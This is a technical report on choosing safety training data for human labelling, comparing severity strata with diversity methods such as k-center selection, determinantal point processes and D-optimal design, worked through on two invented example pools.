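# Combining severity levels with diversity when selecting safety training data

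## The selection problem, with two examples to work on

Safety training data are the prompts, responses and human judgements that developers use to teach a language model to handle harmful requests, or to teach a content classifier (a program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable) what to flag. Developers usually have far more of this material than people can read, so they choose part of it for human labelling. Because some harms are much worse than others, they have reason to label the worst material first. They also have reason to choose a varied set, since many items are near-copies of one another. The two aims lead to different choices when the worst material is rare or looks much like the ordinary material around it.

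### What people label, and why labels are scarce

The pool is the set of unlabelled prompts and responses. The labelling budget is the fixed number of items that the developer can pay people to label. The type of item depends on the system being trained. For fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on good examples, an item is a prompt, and a person writes or approves the response. For a reward model, which scores responses so that a language model can learn to produce better ones, an item is a prompt with two responses, and a person marks the better one. For a safety classifier, an item is a prompt, alone or with one response, and a person marks it safe or unsafe.

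In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe a public dataset with 265,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 comparisons between two answers. They trained a classifier on the single pairs, and used the comparisons to train a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm. In one example, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer explains how to use an intermediary, and annotators marked it unsafe and moderately harmful. Another answer to the same prompt warns of the consequences and suggests a lawyer, and annotators marked it safe. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) give a similar example of a question about building a bomb, where answers can range from a refusal to a general outline to working instructions with links to suppliers. Severity therefore depends partly on the answer, and can't be fully determined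 from a pool of prompts alone.

Labels cost money, though sometimes very little. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 94% of practitioners called labelling a limiting factor. In that study, crowd workers answered two yes-or-no questions about each German TikTok comment for about 8 cents, so 500 labels cost around $42. Even at crowd-work prices, the costs add up. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, attributes the size of its human-labelled sample, 1,000 posts or about 1% of the material, to labour costs.

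Expertise and distress are harder limits. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians, including psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed over 1,800 responses about serious mental health situations. The reviewers agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so one opinion may not settle a label. *STEMTOX* (2025), a project on toxic memes, limited annotators to 50 items a day to protect their mental health, so one person would need ten working days to label 500. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), researchers obtained separate ethics approvals for the labelling because reading toxic text carries risk. Ji and colleagues had more than 28 annotators, and found late in the project that the quality inspectors who checked the labels had become the main bottleneck.

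Careful selection matters less if a language model can label the whole pool. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label some 25,000 comments for $28, and classifiers trained on those labels beat classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels that cost $316. They also tried four ways of selecting items for labelling, two of them based on diversity, and none reliably beat random sampling. This is evidence against elaborate selection, but it may not apply to rare harms. About 22% of their comments were hostile, so a random 500 would contain more than 100 hostile examples, whereas it would contain far fewer examples of a rare harm. They also needed 1,200 human-labelled comments to evaluate the classifiers. Ji and colleagues report that most models tend to refuse when given sensitive material, so GPT-4 proposed labels for their dataset and people kept control of the result.

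### Embeddings, coverage and strata

To compare thousands of items without reading them, developers turn each one into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that a neural network computes so that similar items lie close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal, that is, at right angles. Ji and colleagues used it to get varied pairs of responses. For each first response they generated ten candidates for the second, kept the three with the lowest cosine similarity to the first, threw out garbled text and picked one of the remaining candidates at random. Yin and colleagues used embeddings to thin out a collection of queries: they grouped the queries into clusters of similar items and kept one random query from each. This gets rid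 of near-copies. It can also get rid of a query that is much worse than its neighbours, because closeness in an embedding is no guarantee of equal harm.

Coverage is how well the chosen items represent the rest of the pool, measured by distance or similarity in the embedding. A worst-case measure takes the largest distance from any pool item to its nearest chosen item. A total measure adds up each pool item's similarity to its nearest chosen item. A single outlier can determine the worst-case figure while barely changing the total, and much of the disagreement between selection methods comes from this difference.

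A stratum is a part of the pool that developers sample separately. For example, Hakimi and colleagues began their selection runs with 30 comments, five from the accounts of each of six political parties, so that no party could be left out by chance. In this report, the strata are severity levels. A floor is the minimum number of labels that the developer guarantees to a stratum.

### Severity, topic and frequency

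A severity level is a rating of how bad a harm would be. Ji and colleagues define three levels by the reach of the harm and by who would have to deal with it. They drew on film and video-game ratings, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and, above all, the AI company Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The last column below gives their examples for one topic, privacy violation.

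| Level | Harm | Response needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a small, local effect; within the law | Simple personal measures | Someone accidentally reveals a friend's contact details |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, even death; possibly illegal | Government or a professional agency | Someone discloses health or financial records without permission |
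| Severe | Harm to groups: mass casualties, large economic or environmental losses | National or international resources | A breach exposes millions of sensitive records |

The death of one person can count as moderate on this scale, because the severe level is for harm to groups. A company that worries mainly about suicide would want a different threshold. The levels are a policy choice, and anything a developer builds on them reflects that choice.

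Ji and colleagues also sort harms by topic, separately from severity, into 19 categories, including violence, drugs, cybercrime, privacy violation and animal abuse. Most categories occur at every severity level. Cybercrime, for example, ranges from online pranks to attacks on vital national infrastructure. The two exceptions are copyright, which has no severe cases, and human trafficking, which has no minor ones. An item can also have several topics at once. The answer about bribery counts as privacy violation, economic crime and white-collar crime, but has a single severity level for all three.

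Yin and colleagues grade severity differently. They use 11 topics, each with its own rubric and four harmful levels. This suits a platform that wants a strict rule for one topic and a loose one for another. It works less well for comparing severity across topics, since level 4 for profanity may not be as bad as level 4 for weapons. Trading labels in one topic against labels in another requires a common scale, such as the three levels of PKU-SafeRLHF.

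Frequency is different again. Among the unsafe pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, 13.5% are minor, 72.5% moderate and 14% severe, but these shares tell us little about what users ask. Models wrote most of the prompts, and Ji and colleagues instructed them to produce prompts in threes, from minor to severe. (That nearly three quarters of the unsafe pairs still came out as moderate suggests that asking for a severe item is not a sure way to get one.)

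Some serious risks rarely appear in real traffic. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content with threats in 0.017%, as reported in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, an early account of OpenAI's moderation system. At that rate, a random sample of 500 prompts would contain an average of 0.2 prompts about self-harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but warned that both estimates could change materially. These estimates count messages from people who may be in danger, not harmful answers, but developers who want experts to label such conversations still have to find them first.

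### Two invented examples

No dataset supplied the numbers in the two examples that follow. They are inventions, small enough to work through by hand.

The first example, the running pool, has 10,000 items and a budget of 500 labels. It has no harmless items, though real pools contain many. The 100 severe items fall into 20 subtypes of five items each, and each subtype can represent a distinct way of causing large-scale harm. Each severity level also has a weight, which is how much one item at that level counts relative to one minor item. A level's total weighted harm is its weight multiplied by its number of items.

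| Level | Items | Severity weight | Total weighted harm | Average count in a random 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 7,000 | 1 | 7,000 | 350 |
| Moderate | 2,900 | 10 | 29,000 | 145 |
| Severe | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 5 |

The moderate level accounts for 63% of the total harm of 46,000, the severe level for 22% and the minor level for 15%. A severe item counts ten times as much as a moderate one, but there are 29 moderate items for every severe one, so the moderate level contributes more overall. This result depends on the weights, which are illustrative. With a severe weight of 290, the severe and moderate levels would tie. With a weight of 1,000, which does not seem absurd when comparing mass casualties with a rude remark, the severe level would account for nearly three quarters of the total. The best division of labels also depends on how much a model learns from each further label,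 so total harm alone does not determine it.

In a uniform random sample, every item has the same 5% chance of selection. The sample would contain five severe items on average and typically between three and seven, but roughly one sample in 170 would have none. Each of the 20 severe subtypes has about a 23% chance of getting at least one label, so the sample would miss 15 or 16 of them on average. The running pool is generous in having 100 severe items. At the rate that Markov and colleagues found for self-harm, 10,000 raw prompts would contain only four self-harm prompts.

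The second example has 100 items in three clusters. Cluster A holds 90 items, B holds 9 and C holds 1. Items in the same cluster are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Items from different clusters are orthogonal, with a similarity of 0. Exactly one of the 100 items is severe, and the example comes in two versions:

- In version one the severe item is C, alone and far from everything else.
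- In version two the severe item is one of the 90 in A.

Version two could arise if ninety users ask, in almost the same words, how to get into an account without the password, and one of the accounts belongs to the operator of a power grid. Labeling one item at random has a 1% chance of finding the severe item in either version. A method that relies on the embedding alone has to treat the two versions alike, since their clusters have the same layout. That layout sets the severe item apart in version one, but in version two it provides almost no information about which of the 90 is severe.

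### Five views of what to label

Developers could spend their labels on pools like these in at least five ways:

- Spread the labels by distance: with k-center selection, they choose k items so that the largest distance from any pool item to its nearest chosen item is as small as possible.
- Spread them by volume: with a determinantal point process (DPP), they draw a random subset, and a set's probability grows with the volume that its embeddings span, so near-copies seldom turn up together.
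- Follow the data's own frequencies: with cluster-proportional selection, they group the pool into clusters and label each in proportion to its size, which puts most labels on common harms.
- Guarantee each severity level a floor, however few items it has.
- Weight coverage by severity: they take facility location, the score that adds up every pool item's similarity to its nearest chosen item, and make severe items count for more in the sum.

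Which of these is right depends on three questions. The first is whether severe items can be found before people label them, using proxy severity, an estimate from a classifier or a language model. Floors and severity weights need such an estimate, while the other methods can run on the embedding alone. The second is how many labels should go to the few severe items when moderate ones are far more numerous and, on the weights above, carry more harm in total. The third, an empirical question, is whether models trained on such selections are safer than models trained on a random sample of the same size.

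## First view: cover the whole embedding space with k-center selection

k-center selection ignores how many items a region of the embedding holds, and this is the main argument for using it on rare harms. Suppose a thousand people ask for help with the same petty scam, in nearly the same words. One label covers them all, and a second adds almost nothing. Suppose also that one person asks how to contaminate a city's water supply, in words unlike anything else in the pool. That prompt needs a label of its own, and k-center selection gives it the same standing as the thousand. The developer doesn't have to know that the prompt is severe, only that it lies far from everything labelled so far.

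### The objective and the greedy algorithm

Write d(x, y) for the distance between two embeddings. The developer looks for a set S of k items that minimises

r(S) = max over all pool items i of [ min over chosen items j of d(x_i, x_j) ].

This worst-case measure of coverage, r(S), is called the covering radius because balls of this radius around the chosen items contain the whole pool. Items that already have labels count as chosen.

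Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in reasonable time. Developers therefore use a greedy method, farthest-first traversal:

1. Pick one item at random.
2. For every other item, find the distance to the nearest chosen item.
3. Add the item for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k items.

For the running pool this takes about 5 million distance calculations (10,000 items times 500 labels), which is a trivial amount of computing.

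Gonzalez (1985), in *Clustering to Minimize the Maximum Intercluster Distance*, proved that a greedy method always gets within twice the optimum if the distances obey the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). To show this for the covering radius, let r be the radius that the greedy method ends with, and let p be an item at distance r from its nearest chosen item. Each chosen item was at least r from the earlier ones when the algorithm added it, so the k chosen items and p make k + 1 items that are all at least r apart. The best possible solution covers the pool with k balls of some radius r*. Two of the k + 1 items must share a ball, so they are at most 2r* apart, and r is therefore at most 2r*.

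The greedy radius can be as much as twice the optimal one. If items sit at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line and only one can be labeled, the best choice is the middle item, which gives a radius of 1. A greedy run that starts at 0 gives a radius of 2.

Cosine distance, 1 − cos(u, v), violates the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two 45-degree steps are about 0.29 each, which adds up to less than the direct distance of 1. This matters little in practice because, for vectors of length 1, the straight-line distance √(2 − 2cos(u, v)) ranks pairs in the same order. The greedy method therefore picks the same items with either distance, and its guarantee holds for the straight-line distance.

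### k-center on the two invented examples

In the hundred-item example, items in the same cluster are about 0 apart and items in different clusters are √2, or about 1.41, apart. In version one the severe item is C. Two labels leave at least one cluster unlabeled, so the radius is 1.41 whichever items are labeled. Labeling B therefore gives the same radius as labeling C, although B has nine items and C has one. The greedy method usually starts in A, and then all ten items in B and C tie for farthest. If it breaks the tie at random, C gets one of the first two labels about 10% of the time, against 2% for a random sample of two. With three labels, each cluster must get one to bring the radius down to about 0, so k-center always selects C. A random sample of three would include it 3% of the time.

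In version two, the severe item is one of the 90 in A. K-center again puts one of its three labels in each cluster, so the label in A lands on the severe item about 1.1% of the time. Random sampling does better here, at 3%, because it usually puts more than one label in A. A fourth k-center label would go to whichever item differs most from the labelled item in its cluster, and that difference might be the words about the power grid or just a spelling mistake.

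The running pool has 20 severe subtypes of five items each. If every subtype forms a tight cluster far from everything else, and the pool has no more than 500 such clusters, k-center labels at least one item of every subtype. A random sample would miss 15 or 16 of the subtypes. But a pool of varied user prompts could easily have more than 500 clusters, and then some clusters, severe or not, get no label. The benefit also depends on whether severe items lie apart from other items in the embedding, which is an empirical question.

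### From covering radius to training loss

The best-known theoretical argument for k-center comes from Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Active learning means choosing which items to label so that a model learns as much as possible from them. Sener and Savarese looked for a core-set, a small subset such that a model trained on it does about as well on the remaining items. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

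| average loss on the pool − average loss on the chosen items | ≤ δ(λ₁ + λ₂LC) + √(L² ln(1/γ) / 2n).

Here δ is the covering radius, L the largest possible loss on one item, C the number of classes and n the size of the pool. The Lipschitz constants λ₁ and λ₂ limit how fast the loss and the probability of each label can change with distance. The theorem also assumes that the model makes no errors on the chosen items. Sener and Savarese proved that the limit on the loss holds for convolutional networks, a common type of image model, when the loss is the straight-line distance between the predicted and desired class probabilities. Their experiments used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which their proof doesn't cover.

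The number of labels does not appear in the bound. A new label lowers the bound only if it shrinks the covering radius, so a thousand labels on the same petty scam lower it no more than one does. Minimising the bound is the same as solving the k-center problem.

For rare harms the guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it concerns the average loss. In the running pool, with L = 1 and γ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.012. A model completely wrong on all 100 severe items would raise the average loss by only 100/10,000 = 0.01, which fits inside that term even if the covering radius were zero. The reasoning behind the bound also limits the expected loss on each item, which is closer to what a safety team wants. This holds only if nobody could reasonably have given the labelled neighbour a different label.

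That condition is an obstacle in safety work. Ayres, Bermudez and colleagues (2026) derive a similar bound in *Group-invariant Coresets for Data-efficient Active Learning*, with a separate term for doubtful labels. If each chosen label has a 25% chance of differing from a second draw of that label, this term is half the maximum loss, and reducing the radius doesn't remove it. Doubt on this scale is plausible, since the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI disagreed with each other about 25% of the time.

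The assumption that labels change gradually fails in version two. Suppose the request about the power grid lies 0.01 from an ordinary login request, and the label changes from certainly moderate to certainly severe over that distance. Then λ₂ must be at least 100. With three classes and a radius of 0.01, the term δλ₂LC is 3, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 1, so the bound gives no information. No other selection method can avoid this problem using geometry alone. In *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling*, Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset in which one randomly placed item has a loss of 1 and all the others have a loss of 0. Without further assumptions, no method that checks only a small fraction of the items can reliably detect that item. They call this worst case unrealistic, but version two comes close to it.

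### The farthest items are often junk

Sener and Savarese tested their method on three image datasets. They trained a network on a small random set of labelled images, used its last layer as the embedding, and then chose more images to label. Their method beat random sampling and every other method they tried. Its advantage was smaller with 100 classes than with 10, as expected from the factor C in the bound. Labelling cluster centres did poorly, which they attributed to the centres missing the tails of the data. A developer would hope to find the rarest harms in those tails.

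Later comparisons were less favourable to k-center. *Cold PAWS* (Mannix and Bondell, 2023) measured how often a method labels at least one image of every class when it starts with no labels. The tests used four image datasets, budgets of up to 100 labels and 20 runs for each combination. Greedy k-center succeeded in 68% of runs on average and random sampling in 67%. k-medoids, which picks real items as cluster centres and minimises the sum of distances instead of the largest one, succeeded in 75% to 90%, depending on the embedding. A safety team would ask a similar question about its harm categories. However, the classes in these datasets were equal or only moderately unequal in size, so the test favours methods that select items where most of the data lies, and it provides little evidence about a class with one item in 10,000.

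A likely reason for the poor results is that the farthest items are often strange in ways that don't matter. Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020) give clear examples in *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, used greedy k-center to choose a subset, and then trained a new network on that subset alone. The chosen images included aeroplanes against deep green or black backgrounds, an overexposed sunset, cars and birds half hidden by fences and bushes, and animals that were hardly visible. With 300 images, the new network reached 22.8% accuracy, compared with 31.2% for a random subset of the same size. With 1,500 images, the accuracies were 42.4% and 51.4%.

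Mundt and colleagues then corrupted 7.5% of the images with noise, blur, fog and similar defects. The k-center subset included many of the corrupted images, yet accuracy barely changed. They attribute this to the algorithm already picking unrepresentative outliers, so the corrupted images only replaced other outliers. Because outliers are by definition the farthest items, the algorithm selects them for labeling before typical images.

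These figures measure accuracy on ordinary test images, so learning about unusual images does little to improve them. Unusual examples can matter more in safety data, because an odd prompt may contain a harm that occurs nowhere else, while an oddly lit aeroplane is still an aeroplane. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that k-center neglects common material than that it misses rare severe items. Still, labeling junk leaves fewer labels for severe items.

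Axiotis and colleagues also object that k-center sacrifices relevance for diversity. They prefer objectives that sum distances over the whole pool, each raised to a power z. When z is 1 or 2, a single remote item has only a modest effect on the sum. As z grows, the largest distance dominates, and for very large z the objective becomes k-center. Their method clusters the data, then samples items at random with probabilities that increase with an item's distance from its cluster centre and with the model's loss at that centre. A remote item is therefore more likely to be selected than a typical one, but it isn't guaranteed to be. In their experiments, the method outperformed older selection methods at image classification and at fine-tuning a language model for translation. At linear regression, it roughly matched the leading methods and sometimes beat them.

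The most common way to obtain diversity in text data is to embed the text and then apply k-means or k-center, according to *MADS* (2026), a paper on choosing data for instruction tuning (fine-tuning a language model to follow instructions). k-center's outlier problem also occurs with text. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025), which compares k-center with facility location and DPPs for choosing prompts, warns that k-center often selects isolated outliers. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) argues that good coverage of the training data may matter more for fine-tuning than picking difficult examples. This supports coverage in general, but k-center's worst-case radius is only one way to measure it.

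The method seems better suited to testing. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) embedded a large set of generated queries and used greedy k-center to pick varied scenarios for probing the written rules that developers set for their models. It also used a weighted version that favours some queries over others, much as severity weights would. An unusual scenario is useful in a test even if hardly any user would send it. Generated queries are also likely to contain less junk than raw user traffic, where the items farthest from everything else could be broken text, pasted code or a language that few other users write in.

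### Letting the algorithm ignore some items

Sener and Savarese addressed this weakness by letting the developer set a number of items that the algorithm may leave uncovered, so the radius has to cover only the rest. The algorithm first runs the greedy method to get a radius r, then does a binary search between r/2 and r. At each step, an optimisation program checks whether k balls of the trial radius can cover all but the permitted number of items. The whole procedure took about six minutes to choose 5,000 images, compared with 2 seconds for the greedy step alone, and it improved accuracy slightly. Mannix and Bondell couldn't get it to finish in a reasonable time when they could label only a few items and had no labelled items to start from.

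If the algorithm may ignore one item in the hundred-item example, it now uses two labels on A and B, because this leaves only C uncovered and the radius falls to about 0. Labels on A and C would leave nine items uncovered, eight more than allowed, so the radius would stay at 1.41. The repair therefore breaks the tie between B and C in favor of B, which leaves the severe item unlabeled in version one. Even a third label no longer has to go to C, since the radius is already about 0.

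How much damage this does depends on the allowance. Sener and Savarese allowed one uncovered item in 10,000, which is a single item in the running pool. With five items in each severe subtype, an allowance of one can't remove a subtype, because the other four items still need cover, but it can't remove much junk either. If the pool also contained 100 pieces of garbled text scattered far from everything, the developer would need an allowance of 100 to ignore them all, which is enough to ignore all 100 severe items instead. The algorithm uses only distances, so it drops whichever items let the radius shrink most.

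Other ways of making k-center less drawn to outliers have the same flaw. *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) contrasts it with ProbCover, which fixes the radius in advance and covers as many items as possible. In the hundred-item example, ProbCover's two labels go to A and B, because B adds nine covered items and C adds one. The Repr Filter, one of the strategies in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025), picks at random among items that are dissimilar enough to everything chosen so far, instead of picking the most dissimilar one. This should bring in less junk, but a lone severe item is then no more likely to be picked than any other item that passes the threshold.

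A developer could also remove junk before selection, as Ji and colleagues did with garbled text. This takes little effort and is probably worth doing. But some users disguise harmful requests with odd spellings or encodings, and a crude filter would delete those too.

A more exact repair would control which items the algorithm may ignore. *A Constant Approximation for Colorful k-Center* (2019) studies a version of the problem in which each item has a "colour" and the solution must cover a minimum number of items of each colour. With a single colour, this is k-center with outliers. With severity levels as colours, a developer could require the solution to cover all 100 severe items but only 95% of the minor ones. *Fair Colorful k-Center Clustering* (2020) mentions an algorithm whose radius is at most four times the best possible when the number of colours is fixed, as it is with three severity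 levels.

One drawback is that the developer needs a proxy severity for every item. Another is that a severe item can be covered without being labelled, because it counts as covered if any chosen item, even a minor one, lies within the radius. In version two, labelling one ordinary login request would cover the severe request about the power grid.

### Near-copies that look far apart

k-center avoids redundancy only if near-copies lie close together in the embedding. When they don't, it can waste labels on several versions of one item. Ayres and colleagues studied this with rotated images. They built pools containing six to ten rotated versions of each source image, and compared plain k-center with a version that measures distances between groups, where a group contains all the rotations of one image. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, for the original and the rotated pools. CIFAR-10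 and STL-10 are collections of photographs, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Pool | Random | Plain k-center | k-center on groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.4 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-10, rotated | 76.8 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| STL-10 | 61.8 | 61.3 | 62.4 |
| STL-10, rotated | 57.8 | 61.2 | 62.6 |
| MNIST | 95.9 | 93.0 | 96.2 |
| MNIST, rotated | 95.5 | 94.4 | 95.8 |

Plain k-center did worse than random sampling on all three original datasets, although the gap on STL-10 is within the variation between runs. It did better than random sampling on two of the three rotated datasets. On rotated CIFAR-10, 97% of its labels went to distinct source images, compared with 65% for random sampling. Redundancy therefore strengthens the case for k-center, and safety pools tend to contain a lot of redundancy because users copy each other's prompts and attackers send many variants of the same request.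 Measuring distance between groups added about one more percentage point on each of the rotated photograph datasets. Part of that gain may come from training, because Ayres and colleagues also made the classifier insensitive to rotation in the group version.

A text equivalent might group translations of one request, or the same request inside different role-play stories. It is difficult to decide which changes preserve the meaning. Ayres and colleagues assume that the developer knows this beforehand, and for digits they limited the rotations to 30 degrees either way, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9. In text, swapping one account owner for another can also change the meaning. In their method, a person labels one member of a chosen group, and that label is copied to all the others. If a developer treated the ninety login requests in version two as one group, the person would most likely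 see an ordinary request, and the request about the power grid would get the same lower severity level as the rest.

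## Second view: avoid redundancy with determinantal selection

Like k-center selection, random draws from a determinantal point process (DPP) seldom include several near-copies. But a DPP doesn't have to pick the item farthest from those already chosen, so a piece of garbled text far from everything else usually goes unlabelled, though it is more likely to be picked than an ordinary request.

### Volume as a measure of variety

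A DPP starts from a table L that holds the similarity of every pair of items in the pool. For embeddings of length 1, the entries can be the cosine similarities. Write L_Y for the part of the table that concerns only the items in a set Y. Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, give the probability of drawing exactly the set Y as

P(Y) = det(L_Y) / det(L + I),

where I is the identity matrix and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The size of Y varies from draw to draw, which doesn't suit a fixed labelling budget. A k-DPP therefore allows only sets of k items. Its probabilities are still proportional to det(L_Y), but the denominator is now the sum of the determinants of all sets of that size.

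The determinant is the square of the volume that the vectors span. For two items with similarity s, it is 1 − s², the squared area of the parallelogram their vectors form. The determinant is 1 for orthogonal items, about 0.02 for items with a similarity of 0.99, and 0 for identical items. A given pair of near-copies is therefore about 50 times less likely to be selected than a given pair of unrelated items.

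With three or more items, the volume also falls to zero when one vector is a linear combination of the others, even if no two are alike, as with vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees in a plane. A k-DPP on plain cosine similarities therefore cannot choose more items than the embedding has dimensions, so it cannot select 500 items to label using 384-dimensional embeddings. A common solution is to define similarity as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two items. *Diversity-Aware Active Learning Builds Materials Datasets for Current and Future Objectives* (2026) uses this form to choose materials for testing. The developer must set σ, which determines how close two items must be to count as redundant.

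### Large clusters still have an advantage

In version one of the hundred-item example, the severe item is C, alone in its cluster. If items in the same cluster are exact copies, two from one cluster span no area, so a k-DPP never picks both. With two labels, that leaves 810 pairs that combine an item from A with one from B, 90 that combine A with C, and 9 that combine B with C. These 909 pairs have equal weight and 99 include C, so a k-DPP labels C about 11% of the time, compared with 2% for a random sample and about 10% for greedy k-center. With three labels, only sets with one item from each cluster have any volume, so a k-DPP always labels C.

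That certainty depends on the copies being exact. The table shows the chance of labelling C when items within a cluster are merely similar.

| Similarity within a cluster | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 10.8% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 10.0% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 5.9% | 13% |
| Random sample, for comparison | 2% | 3% |

At a similarity of 0.99, a set with two items from A and one from B has only 2% of the weight of a set with one item from each cluster. But there are 36,045 sets of the first kind and only 810 of the second, so their combined weights are nearly equal. Repulsion lowers the weight of each redundant set, but a large enough cluster offsets this by producing many more of them.

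The running pool gives a similar result. Suppose its 9,900 minor and moderate items form 990 clusters of ten exact copies, each of the 20 severe subtypes forms a cluster of five, and all the clusters are unrelated. A cluster of n items then gets a label with a probability close to

λn / (1 + λn),

where λ is whatever value makes the expected number of labels come to 500, here about 0.1. A cluster of ten gets a label 50% of the time and a severe subtype 33% of the time. On average the draw reaches six or seven of the 20 severe subtypes, compared with four or five for a random sample. For small clusters the chance grows almost in proportion to size, as it does in random sampling. For large ones it levels off near 1, so the thousandth copy of a scam adds nothing. DPP sampling thus softens the effect of cluster size without removing it, and rare harms are usually in the small clusters.

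### Drawing a set or taking the largest

A developer can also look for the set with the largest volume instead of drawing at random. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so the usual method is a greedy one that starts with one item and repeatedly adds the item that most increases the logarithm of the determinant. This is the item whose vector lies farthest from the space the chosen vectors span, whereas k-center adds the item farthest from its nearest chosen neighbour. The number of copies of an item makes no difference to either method. In the hundred-item example, greedy maximisation with three labels always includes C, even at a similarity of 0.99, where random draws include it only about half the time. With two labels, B and C span the same area as A and B, so the result depends on how the algorithm breaks ties.

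Like k-center, greedy maximisation tends to select outliers. Suppose the example pool again contains 100 scattered pieces of garbled text. If ordinary requests overlap even slightly in the embedding and the garbled texts overlap with nothing, the greedy method selects the garbled texts for labelling early. With the clusters described above, a random draw gives each garbled text about a 9% chance of selection, so about nine of the 500 labels go to garbled text. A severe request that is one of a kind also has only a 9% chance, because its position in the embedding doesn't distinguish it from the garbled texts.

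The greedy method has modest guarantees. Kathuria and Deshpande (2016), in *On Sampling and Greedy MAP Inference of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes*, report that it reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible log-determinant, provided that adding an item never lowers the score. The guarantee doesn't carry over to the volume, because a small shortfall in the logarithm can be a large one in the volume. They get better sets by running the greedy method and then swapping a chosen item for an unchosen one whenever this raises the determinant enough.

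Evidence on which version works better comes mostly from other tasks. When Kulesza and Taskar chose sentences for summaries of news articles, an approximation to the most probable set worked better than a random draw. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), greedy k-DPP selection of reference examples gave only a small improvement over uniform random sampling. Closer to safety work, *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) uses random DPP draws to pick examples for detecting harmful content. The results on news articles are weak evidence about which version handles rare severe harms better, because a summary can leave out an unusual sentence without losing much.

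### The same determinant in experimental design

Statisticians arrived at this determinant from a different question: which measurements tell an experimenter most about an unknown quantity? Suppose a model predicts labels as a linear function xᵀθ of the embedding x, and θ is unknown. After some items have labels, the plausible values of θ form an ellipsoid. Its volume shrinks as the determinant of the information matrix

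M = Σ x xᵀ (summed over the labelled items)

grows. D-optimal design chooses the items that maximise log det(M).

The link to a DPP is the identity det(I + XXᵀ) = det(I + XᵀX), where X has one chosen embedding per row. XXᵀ is the similarity table of the chosen items, and XᵀX is M. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* accordingly treats highest-volume selection as equivalent to D-optimal design. The added I represents prior knowledge about θ and changes the value of repeats. One item scores 2, two copies score 3 and two orthogonal items score 4. A second copy still adds value because the labels are noisy, and labelling a similar item again helps average out the noise. This seems to describe safety labelling, where even experts often disagree, better than a rule against any repetition does.

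*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem (1960), which implies that a D-optimal design, the one with the largest determinant, also minimizes the maximum uncertainty about any item's prediction. In the hundred-item example, such a design puts a third of the labels on each cluster, so if people could label an item repeatedly, C alone would get 10 of 30 labels.

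### Choosing pairs for a reward model

D-optimal design has become a common way to choose comparisons for reward models. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability p that a person prefers the first response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If the reward is linear in the embedding, the information matrix becomes

M = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ,

where z is the difference between the embeddings of the two responses. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a toss-up and below 0.05 when one response wins 95% of the time. A valuable pair therefore combines a large difference in the embedding with an uncertain outcome.

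In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared eight ways of choosing pairs from Anthropic's published helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round they drew 500 prompts, selected between 125 and 1,000 comparisons for labelling, and retrained a small reward model on embeddings from one of three open language models. They then measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was. D-optimal selection did better than the other methods and varied less between runs, whether or not it accounted for earlier labels. The labels came from existing reward models rather than human annotators, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when annotators disagree. It also didn't measure performance on severe harms separately.

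For large pools, Shen and colleagues approximate the determinant by a sum with one term per pair and take the pairs with the largest terms. This removes much of the repulsion, because two near-identical pairs have near-identical terms and can both enter the same batch. If we treated single items like pairs in the hundred-item example and left out the factor p(1 − p), an item's score would be one divided by the size of its cluster, which is 1 for C, 1/9 for each item in B and 1/90 for each in A. Ten labels would go to C and all nine copies in B, and none to A. This works very well for finding C in version one, but the severe item in version two is one of the 90 in A, which would all tie for the lowest score.

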